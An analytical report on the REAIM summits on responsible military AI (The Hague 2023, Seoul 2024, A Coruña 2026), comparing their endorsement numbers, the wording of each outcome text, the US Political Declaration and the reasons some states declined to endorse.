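# Falling endorsement of the REAIM summit documents on military AI, 2023 to 2026

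## What the REAIM summits are and what endorsing a text means

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in 2023. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups have met three times, in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit ended with a short text for governments to endorse: the Call to Action (2023), the Blueprint for Action (2024) and the Pathways to Action (2026). Governments that endorse a text publicly state their support for it but take on no legal duty.

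Support fell between Seoul and A Coruña, but the size of the drop depends on when the A Coruña supporters are counted. When the Seoul summit closed, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). On the closing day in A Coruña, 35 states supported the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), about 43 per cent fewer than in Seoul. More governments joined after the summit, and by July 2026 the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, which reduced the drop to about 26 per cent. The July comparison slightly favours A Coruña because it includes five months of late joiners, while the Seoul figure is from the closing day.

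### Military AI beyond weapons

For years diplomats treated military AI mainly as a question about autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe these as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Armed forces also want AI for many other purposes. The opening of the REAIM Blueprint, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), lists command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics alongside military operations.

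The draft timetable for A Coruña, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)*, lists six rooms for the afternoon session on military applications, one of them for AI-enabled weapons. Another room covered cyber operations, electronic warfare and decision support. Topics in the other rooms included personnel management, supply planning, predictive maintenance (software that estimates when a part will fail) and mine clearance.

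Much of the difficulty with military AI involves decision support. Suppose a headquarters receives drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images faster than its staff can go through them. A program compares the material, marks a building as a probable ammunition store, ranks it above two other sites and suggests which unit could strike it. An officer then decides. The program is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't fire anything. But if the officer has ninety seconds and no way to check the ranking, much of the decision rests with the software. Governments and other bodies raised this kind of concern when the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI in 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that many of them thought the risks were especially present where AI supports decisions to use force.

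### Why the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate forum

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of governmental experts has led these talks since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

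That mandate is narrow. Software that sorts drone footage for an analyst, for example, was never on the agenda. Delegations have also disagreed about the mandate's limits. Bruun and colleagues describe how China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the working description of the weapons, while most states wanted to remove it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks.

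The other constraint is the consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a result. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), one Dutch member of parliament warned that a country such as Russia could refuse regulation, and asked whether the government should start an initiative outside the CCW. After more than ten years of discussion, the Geneva group had agreed on core principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but it had not agreed on which weapons to prohibit.

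REAIM goes back to a motion that the Dutch MP Koopmans and colleagues put forward in April 2019. By July 2022 the foreign and defence ministers had planned a conference, which they described in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022). The conference would cover the use of force and the preparation and decision-making that lead up to it, so it would include data analysis and decision support as well as weapons. The ministers had already begun talks with 17 countries about a possible political outcome. In a further letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), they explained that they wanted companies and universities to take part because most AI development happens in the civilian sector. By then they had approached South Korea, which agreed to co-host.

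The ministers said more than once that REAIM was not a way round the Geneva veto. They wrote in 2022 that they did not intend to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. After the first summit they repeated the point in a letter of June 2023, also in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), saying that REAIM had a wider subject than the expert group and offered no alternative platform for formal decisions on the group's subject. Their reasoning is in *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023). Hammelburg, an MP, asked why the government had not used the summit to commit countries to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The two ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, that few states wanted to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and that all the major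 military powers belonged to the CCW. They doubted that a treaty without those powers could work.

So the wider subject is the better-documented reason for a separate forum. The consensus rule still matters to the comparison, because an objecting state can block a document in Geneva but can only withhold its endorsement at a REAIM summit. Withholding it has very little consequence for that state. China declined to support the Blueprint in 2024, and the text went ahead.

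### How a summit runs

A summit lasts two days, with a separate meeting for ministers and panels, smaller sessions and an exhibition for everyone else. In Seoul, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired a roundtable where representatives of more than 90 states gave their national views. The wider programme had three keynote panels and 47 breakout sessions. Korean companies demonstrated military uses of AI in the hotel lobby throughout the summit and, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also used the occasion to promote their products.

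The Hague had a similar mix, with about 2,000 participants. Outside organisations ran most of the 45 or more breakout sessions, on subjects from drone swarms to AI in nuclear command. According to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), Amnesty International asked people to sign a petition against killer robots while companies displayed robot dogs. In A Coruña, where more than 1,500 people registered, the UN's disarmament research institute led sessions on turning principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

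Diplomats call this format multistakeholder, meaning that it is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The 2023 Call to Action uses the word throughout. Paragraph 2 of the Pathways to Action describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative", adding a term that does not appear in the 2023 text. The planning papers suggest that "State-led" describes control governments already had. Spain's agreement with the city of A Coruña, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026), puts three Spanish ministries in charge of the programme and of inviting foreign authorities. The foreign ministry also ran the regional consultations. The same agreement describes REAIM as an "incubator" where states, industry, academics and civil society exchange ideas.

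Work on the text starts long before the summit. The Dutch ministers wrote that the Call to Action came out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and also reflected talks with business, academics and civil society. Before Seoul, the organisers held workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online event for Europe and North America, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. This leaves little drafting for the summit itself, and the draft programme for A Coruña gave the final statement half an hour.

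### What endorsing involves

At the end of a summit, the host presents the text and the states that support it. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) spoke of "the unequivocal support of more than 60 countries" for the Blueprint, then closed the Seoul summit with the Blueprint's endorsement. The number of supporting states at that point is the closing-day count, which is the figure newspapers report.

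On paper, almost anyone can support a REAIM text, but the endorsement totals count only states, so support from a company or university does not change them. REAIM (2023) addressed the Call to Action to governments, industry, knowledge institutions, international organisations and others, and its last point is an invitation to "all stakeholders worldwide". Spain's list for the Pathways, however, contains only states, and the Dutch ministers reported the result in The Hague as a number of countries.

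A government that is not ready to endorse a text on the last day of a summit can join later, and the host then adds its name to a public list. Spain's list grew from 35 names on 5 February 2026 to 40 by 26 February, when RSIS published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and to 45 by July. The Dutch government also kept its list up to date after the Hague summit and promised to keep involving countries that had not yet been able to join. Neither the Call to Action nor the Pathways sets a deadline for joining. Spain's list gives no dates or reasons, so readers cannot tell whether a late joiner changed its mind or needed more time to get the text approved at home.

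"Endorsed" is the accurate verb for what states did with these documents, and Lee used it for Seoul in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Signing a treaty is a formal legal act. Many treaties then require ratification, and their clauses fix when they enter into force. The Call to Action and the Pathways have no such clauses. People still often write that states "signed" the documents. Dawn used the word for A Coruña, and a Dutch government paper to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, describes the Blueprint as both signed by 61 countries and non-binding.

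The texts are also loosely worded. Under paragraph 23 of the REAIM Pathways, states would share information about their policies where this is consistent with national security, and would take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", with each government judging for itself what is appropriate.

Some passages concern legal duties that come from other sources. For instance, the Pathways call for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that have joined it to review new weapons. Endorsing a summit text does not change whether a state has this duty.

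Nobody checks what endorsers do afterwards, either. RSIS complained in 2025 that the Blueprint had no guidance on implementation and no institutional structure to support it. The Pathways contain more practical advice, such as keeping audit trails and naming a responsible official in each country, but they do not require governments to report to anyone. In September 2025 the Global Commission, an expert body the organisers had announced at The Hague, recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue, but RSIS found no trace of it in the Pathways.

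Attending a summit does not commit a country to endorsing its text, and endorsing the text does not make it binding. News reports can blur these distinctions. In A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 had endorsed the text by the end of the closing day, but it bound none of them. A country that attended without endorsing may have disliked the text, or its government may still have been considering it.

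Endorsements still matter to those who hope the summits will produce a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. RSIS argued that a binding agreement on military AI may not come soon, if at all, and that restraint may depend on norms that processes like REAIM help to entrench. The Dutch ministers wanted international agreements on rules for military AI in the long run, with the Call to Action as a first step. On either view, the number of governments that endorse a text is evidence of how widely they share the expectation, and RSIS called endorsement of the Pathways a barometer of support for limits on military AI. The measure is crude because Malta's endorsement counts as much as one from the United States would, and because a government can endorse a text and change nothing, or follow most of its advice without endorsing it.

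## The Hague, February 2023: the United States and China endorse a general text

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands put attendance at some 2,000 delegates. Other counts range from 1,700 in SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* to 2,500 in Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. All of these are far more than the 200 or so people, mostly officials, who usually attend the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. Eighty governments took part, some represented by ministers. Counts of the states that endorsed the Call to Action vary from 57 to a little over 60.

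The endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which did not attend. Ukraine did not attend either. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, a Reuters report from the summit, wrote that the organisers had not invited Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis from the following month, also reported that Russia was not invited. Neither account quotes a Dutch official on the decision, but nothing in the other coverage contradicts them. Russia's absence from the list was therefore not a refusal to endorse the text. Leaving Russia out also fits poorly with the Dutch ministers' argument that rules for military AI need the major military powers.

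Boulanin, who took part in the summit, reports that the organisers listed states as supporters unless they opted out, and circulated the final text so late that some governments could not study it properly. By this account, a country's name on the list shows that it did not object, but not necessarily that it chose to support the text.

### The Call to Action

The REAIM Call to Action has a short preamble and 25 points. Points 1 to 16 are mostly about opportunities and risks. The endorsers accept, for example, that AI could reduce harm to civilians (point 2), that they cannot foresee all its effects (point 3), and that soldiers who use it should understand its limits, including biases in the data (point 13). Points 17 to 25 call on states to build up knowledge and share it, on researchers to study how people and machines work together, and on companies to exchange good practices as far as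 national security and commercial secrecy allow.

Point 6 comes closest to a promise about the conduct of war. In it, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and undertake to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for them. But a person can be accountable for a decision without having had much control over it. The officer with ninety seconds to approve a target has no real chance to check the ranking. If the building turns out to be a school, the officer can still be held accountable for the strike, which satisfies point 6.

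Point 12 partly fills that gap. In it the endorsers stress safeguards and human oversight, but ask readers to remember "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That phrase could be a warning that hurried people make poor supervisors, so the system needs other protections as well, or it could excuse less supervision when time is short. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* treated it as a caveat, and set it beside a remark by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who told the summit that a human always has to make the decision but added that there were exceptions.

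According to point 8, armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, while those that adopt it before enough research, testing and assurance may cause unintended harm. The first risk is an argument for moving quickly, which is unusual in a text about restraint. The endorsers conclude only that they should exchange more lessons about reducing risk, and each government still decides how much testing is enough.

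Point 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI, but it sets no minimum content or deadline and includes no request to publish the result. It could have been the most practical part of the document, because armed forces follow national rules. Several endorsers already had such policies. According to Just Security, the US Department of Defense published ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and updated its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023. Britain and France also had national policies, and the NATO allies had agreed on common principles in 2021.

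The verbs suggest how little the text required of its endorsers. Seven of the first sixteen points open with "We recognise", and others with "acknowledge", "note" or "realise". Four of the last nine open with "We invite". A government can recognise a risk without acting on it, and it can ignore an invitation. Firmer wording is rare. Besides the undertaking in point 6, the endorsers commit in point 17 to continuing the global dialogue, and two sentences in point 10 use "should", one about handling data lawfully and the other about setting up quality controls from the early design phase.

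The document never uses the word "weapon", so it does not address autonomous weapons. It does not address nuclear weapons either, although the preamble mentions unintended escalation and the breakout sessions discussed AI in nuclear command. It mentions testing once, in point 8, but sets no standard that a system would have to meet. It also has no procedure for reviewing progress, so governments could return to the next summit without having to show what they had done since the last one.

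### Why the United States and China could both accept it

These gaps explain much of why two rivals endorsed the same text. Neither government's reported remarks at the summit explain its endorsement, so what follows is an inference from the text and their known positions.

Endorsing the Call to Action required almost nothing of the United States, which already had national principles of the kind that point 19 recommends. Sterling noted that the United States and other powerful countries had been reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI for fear of falling behind their rivals. The Call to Action set no such limits, and point 8 acknowledged that fear.

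China wanted the discussion to take place elsewhere. Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands and head of its delegation, told the summit that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a stronger voice. He also said that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage and hegemony. China had taken this line before. In 2021, it submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to the CCW, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

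Nothing in the Call to Action conflicts with that preference. The document never names the UN, but it does not present REAIM as a replacement, and point 16 encourages companies, academics and civil society to contribute to discussions "at the multilateral level". Point 15 adds that developing countries in particular should benefit from international exchange. So China could take part in the new forum without accepting any new restriction, and still argue for the UN. If Boulanin is right about the opt-out procedure, it did not even need to state its agreement. Just Security was already unsure in March 2023 whether China would engage any further, and China declined to support the more specific text in Seoul the next year.

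### Israel and others that did not endorse

Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the Call to Action. The reason is uncertain. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that Israel feared such a commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies, but quoted no official. The Jewish Press (2023) also gave no official reason, but compared the decision to Israel's long-standing refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

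Ynet's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a nonbinding text could hardly have restricted Israel. Israel may also have wanted to avoid even a loose political standard that others could later build on. Its conduct in Geneva that spring is consistent with this. Boulanin describes how Israel and Russia pushed to delete terms such as "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" from a draft report on autonomous weapons, arguing that international humanitarian law did not already contain them. Israel was objecting there to new standards in general, and it may have objected to the Call to Action for the same reason, although no Israeli statement confirms this.

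India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria also did not sign. Courthouse News counted twenty participating countries that had not signed by the end of the summit, for reasons that were unclear at the time. Just Security places Brazil, South Africa and Austria among the states invested in banning autonomous weapons, and leaves open whether they saw REAIM as helping or threatening that goal. To Boulanin's knowledge, some governments also complained about the process, in which a small and mainly Western group had written the text. The Dutch ministers' account of wide consultations can also be true if many governments gave their views on the text but few drafted it.

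### The Political Declaration

On the second day of the summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it. Like the Call to Action, it is not legally binding, but it is much more specific and is addressed only to states.

The first version had 12 guidelines. By November 2023 the United States had revised it after talks with other governments, and the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* now contains ten measures. They include:

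- legal reviews or similar steps to keep the use of military AI within international law;
- oversight by senior officials of high-consequence applications, including weapons;
- training that helps personnel resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking it through;
- explicit, well-defined uses for each system, with rigorous testing across its whole life;
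- safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Below the measures is a list of six things that endorsing states "will" do, including implementing the measures, making their commitment public, releasing appropriate information about implementation and continuing to meet to discuss it. The Call to Action has no equivalent list. A journalist or an opposition politician could use the list to check a government's record, for example by asking what it had published, but it would be hard to show that a government had failed to "recognise" something.

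The declaration still leaves governments considerable discretion. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain several of its qualifications in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the declaration. One measure requires that a state's defence personnel can audit how its systems were made. It gives no such access to anyone outside the defence establishment, as Steene and Jenks point out, so other states would have to take the results on trust.

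The November text also dropped some of the February wording. The February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States to define "appropriate". The November text refers instead to a responsible human chain of command and to "context-informed judgments" by trained personnel. It does not mention exports, while the February version included a request that states consider how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

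Support grew quickly after the revision. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. The total reached 45 within two weeks (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*), 47 by 22 November (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). That month, 161 participants from 60 countries met in the United States and planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Austria had declined to endorse the Call to Action in The Hague but was evidently still willing to discuss responsible military AI.

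China did not join. Analysts told Wang that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options, which fits its acceptance of the vaguer text nine months earlier. Israel was also missing from the November list (U.S. State Department, 2023), despite its close military ties with Washington.

The declaration's present status is unclear, but the United States seems to be neglecting it. In October 2025 the Trump administration told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United States set the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI. Neither the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) nor its *Explanation of vote* against a UN resolution on military AI that autumn mentions the declaration. The delegation cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and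 its ethical principles as proof of American leadership, and it welcomed engagement outside the UN with other nations. The declaration would have been the obvious example of such engagement, so its omission is unlikely to be accidental.

Neither statement withdrew the declaration, and Bruun and colleagues note that the UN secretary-general's 2025 report still listed it among current state-led initiatives. But in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published in February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn referred to the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that REAIM could take over some of this work. Governments can still cite the declaration, but the meetings meant to put it into practice seem to have lapsed.

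### Critics and the hosts' reply

Many who followed the summit thought the Call to Action was too weak. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Sterling that it would let states develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was. She also told Courthouse News that the extra language obscured the way to a binding treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, called the summit a missed opportunity to begin serious talks on new rules.

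According to Boulanin, some civil society participants thought the event dwelt too much on the military benefits of AI and that the companies' displays helped to legitimise military AI. Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, told Bloomberg, "Because of Ukraine, everyone here thinks of themselves as the good guy," and warned that countries can change.

The most constructive criticism came from Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, who accepted that even non-binding agreements are hard to reach but suggested that each government supporting the text draw up a national or regional plan, and that the second summit check on its progress. This would have required neither a treaty nor inspectors. Teeratanabodee also thought it a mistake to cover logistics software and killer robots with the same general language, since the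 danger to civilians is so different. Dutch officials had consulted companies and civil society beforehand, but neither had any part in drafting the document, despite its repeated praise for their involvement.

The hosts did not seriously dispute that the text was modest, but they presented it as a beginning. Before the summit, the Dutch programme coordinator called the event a "first step in a global dialogue". Hoekstra, the foreign minister, said at its close that "we now need to take further steps" and promised that the Netherlands would keep pressing for international agreements. Ed Kronenburg, the Dutch special envoy for the summit, told Bloomberg that the technology was moving so fast that society struggled to keep up, let alone discuss legislation.

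This reply has some merit, because a stricter text would probably have lost the support of China, the United States or both. But a first step is useful only if another follows, and the Call to Action contained no timetable or target for judging whether one had. Outside the text, South Korea announced that it would hold another summit, and Hoekstra announced a Global Commission on AI.

The Commission's job was to raise awareness, clarify how to define military AI, work out how countries could develop and deploy it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) calls it an initiative of the Dutch government. This is more accurate than Boulanin's description of its creation as the key element of the Call to Action, because none of the Call's 25 points mentions it. States that endorsed the Call therefore did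 not commit themselves to the Commission or its findings. At the end of 2023 the Commission's members and work programme had not yet been announced, and its report did not appear until September 2025.

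## Seoul, September 2024: a more specific text, without China

South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Its foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted, raising the number of host governments from two to five. Lee reported that one aim was to keep any single nation from dominating the discussion. Russia again received no invitation because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Ukraine, which had been absent from The Hague, endorsed the new text.

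### The regional consultations

After the Hague summit, some governments complained that a mainly Western group had written the Call to Action. South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations between February and June 2024, before the Seoul summit. The one in Istanbul covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. The other four covered Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Europe and North America.

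*The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) describes what governments said at the five meetings. Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, attended all of them. The four in-person meetings followed a day of forecasting exercises, in which participants worked through cases such as buying a surveillance system from abroad or making a military decision in a tense situation with little time.

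Governments in all regions agreed that military AI must comply with international law, that people must stay accountable for it, and that many countries needed more training and expertise. But their concerns differed. Most Latin American governments were more concerned about organised crime than about war between states, and Costa Rica has no army. In Africa, some governments prioritised the danger of AI in nuclear command systems, while others thought it less relevant to their region. Afina found no consensus on what "responsible" means.

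Governments also disagreed about where the discussions should lead. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others thought existing law was enough. Some valued a forum outside the UN for its flexibility, but others feared it would jeopardise the UN's work. In Europe and North America, the governments most wary of regulation opposed even a document that might lead to a treaty.

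The Blueprint does not take sides on these questions, and it would probably have lost supporters if it had. It does not call for a treaty. Point 18 recommends a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance, and point 19 treats REAIM, the Geneva talks and several UN discussions as complementary. These points fit what governments said in the consultations, but it is uncertain how far the consultations shaped the wording.

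### Peace and security: points 1 to 6

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) divides its 20 points into three parts, on peace and security, implementation, and future governance. All 20 follow from one opening phrase, in which the endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to do what is listed. So even the three points that begin with "Commit" are, read strictly, only invitations to commit, though the governments that joined presumably meant to accept them.

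The first part opens with the principle that military AI should not undermine international peace and stability. Point 2 lists possible benefits, such as greater precision and better verification of arms control agreements. Point 3 lists risks, including an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

Point 4 names five uses that may need particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The list partly meets Teeratanabodee's objection that the Call to Action covered logistics software and killer robots with the same general language. It would clearly include the program that ranks buildings as targets, but not software that orders spare parts. However, no other provision of the Blueprint treats the listed uses differently from the rest. For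 example, an AI-enabled weapon does not have to pass stricter tests than a payroll program.

Point 6 is about keeping harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". In the consultations, governments from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East all raised concerns about armed groups using AI. Point 6 also protects fair access to AI for non-military purposes. Afina explains that controls on the technology could otherwise disadvantage countries with few resources, which benefit most from cheap and open systems.

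### The nuclear clause

Point 5 attracted much of the press attention. It begins with the need to prevent AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. It then calls for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

"Informing" refers to what happens before a leader decides. If a warning system picks up what look like missile launches, software might help to classify the signals, estimate where the missiles are heading and set out possible responses. Under point 5, people should control and take part in the critical steps of that process. "Executing" refers to what happens after the decision, such as confirming that an order is genuine, passing it to the forces and launching the weapons. A system that launched missiles automatically when its sensors detected an attack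 would conflict with the clause at both stages.

The clause does not keep AI out of nuclear command. An analyst could still use AI to sort warning data. Because "critical" is undefined, a government could also exclude its warning software from the clause by calling it helpful but not critical. AFP quoted the sentence without the words "critical to informing and executing", which made the commitment look broader than it is.

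Point 5 does not define "control" either. A president with a few minutes to respond to a machine's warning is in much the same position as the officer with ninety seconds to approve a target. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary on AI and nuclear risk, gives minimum conditions for human control, none of which appear in Point 5. Leaders would have to know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard them.

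The wording predates the Seoul summit by more than two years. It appeared in July 2022 in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised that they "will maintain" human control and described this as consistent with long-standing policy. In February 2023 the United States put the sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration, as something that all states "should" do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

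By November 2023 the United States had removed the clause on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that many of the governments joining the declaration did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The Seoul version adds that the clause is "without prejudice" to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which looks like an answer to that objection. It is also weaker than the original 2022 promise, in which three named governments said what they would do. Point 5 calls human control "especially crucial" but does not make anyone responsible for maintaining it.

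The three Western powers were therefore repeating existing policy when they endorsed point 5. Pakistan's endorsement added more. Depp had noted in March 2024 that Pakistan, India and Israel had made no statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Seoul text, while India, Israel and China attended the summit but did not endorse it. The next summit's text, from A Coruña in 2026, omits the point.

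### Implementation: points 7 to 12

The second part is about what armed forces and governments should do in practice. Point 7 covers compliance with international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, and point 8 stresses national strategies, policies and, where appropriate, legislation. Point 9 then sets out six principles, which it describes as "not exhaustive":

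- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- Armed forces must apply AI in accordance with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this to machines.
- Safeguards should make AI reliable and reduce the risk of malfunctions, including those that come from bias.
- Humans need to stay appropriately involved, including through judgement and control over the use of force.
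- Personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust what an AI system produces.

The last two matter most for decision support. The officer with ninety seconds could satisfy the Call to Action by being accountable for the strike. Under the sixth principle, that officer should also be able to understand why the program ranked one building above another and trace how it did so, which requires a way to check the ranking. But each government can still decide for itself what "appropriately" and "adequately" mean.

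The word "trust" is also a strange choice, since trusting a system too readily is one of the risks. The US-led Political Declaration calls for training against automation bias, a term the Blueprint does not use.

Point 10 lists measures that could put the principles into practice, including testing, continuous monitoring, national oversight, training, and a process of "verification, validation and accreditation". Verification checks whether the developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. Accreditation is official approval for use. For the target-ranking program, validation could mean testing whether it can tell an ammunition store from a school in the country where the army will use it.

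The Seoul text is much more detailed than the Call to Action. But in point 10, governments commit to further discussion and to "promoting dialogue on developing measures", which they could do by attending more meetings.

Under point 11, the endorsers encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures. RSIS considered legal review one of the Blueprint's most promising subjects, but cautioned that few countries can review new weapons and that Additional Protocol I does not define how they should do it. AI makes the task harder because it is a general-purpose technology rather than an object like a missile, so reviewers may struggle to decide what they are assessing.

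Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reassure each other about their military activities. For AI, the European Leadership Network suggests that states could exchange their national principles on human control, give notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and agree on how to communicate after an incident. The Blueprint offers no examples this specific. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that the text set out what kinds of risk assessment states should make and how they could take confidence-building measures. The text is less specific than he suggested, because point 11 calls only for "appropriate" ways to reduce risk and does not describe them.

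Point 12 reassures governments that want to move quickly that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research and innovation without hampering them. Brekelmans made a similar argument at the ministerial meeting, saying that not deploying an AI system "can also come at high costs" for armed forces.

### Future governance: points 13 to 20

The third part is mostly about how the discussion should continue. Points 15 and 16 concern capacity-building, which means helping countries, especially developing ones, gain the knowledge they need to take part. Point 17 covers the collection, storage, exchange and deletion of data. RSIS welcomed this but pointed out that armed forces have no incentive to let outsiders examine their data. In point 20, the endorsers call responsible military AI "a task of generations" and commit to further dialogue.

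The Blueprint has no way to measure progress, which a task for generations needs. Like the Call to Action, it has no deadlines or reporting duties, and it bans no use of AI outright. It also omits some requests from the consultations. Afina describes how small Caribbean states accept help from larger powers in fighting crime, often without learning how those powers use AI in the operations. Afina suggested transparency standards for such cases, but the Blueprint includes none.

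Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and told Lee that many countries might not want to engage if the process went too fast. That may be why China withdrew its support, although its reasons are uncertain.

### Why China did not endorse the Blueprint

China did attend the summit. Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation, which joined the ministerial meeting. According to CISS (2024), a security research centre at Tsinghua University, Chinese experts also took part in several breakout sessions at the South Korean foreign ministry's invitation.

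China gave no reason for its refusal in its public statements after the summit. The main statement is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit, Mao listed the principles that the delegation had presented: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. Mao did not mention the Blueprint, an omission that Fox News (2024) noted. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment.

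The state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the refusal. The article did not deny or explain the refusal.

In Seoul, Ma asked countries, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race, and recommended risk assessment and training. The Blueprint covers all of these subjects, at least in general terms, so it is unclear from China's stated principles which part of the text, if any, China objected to.

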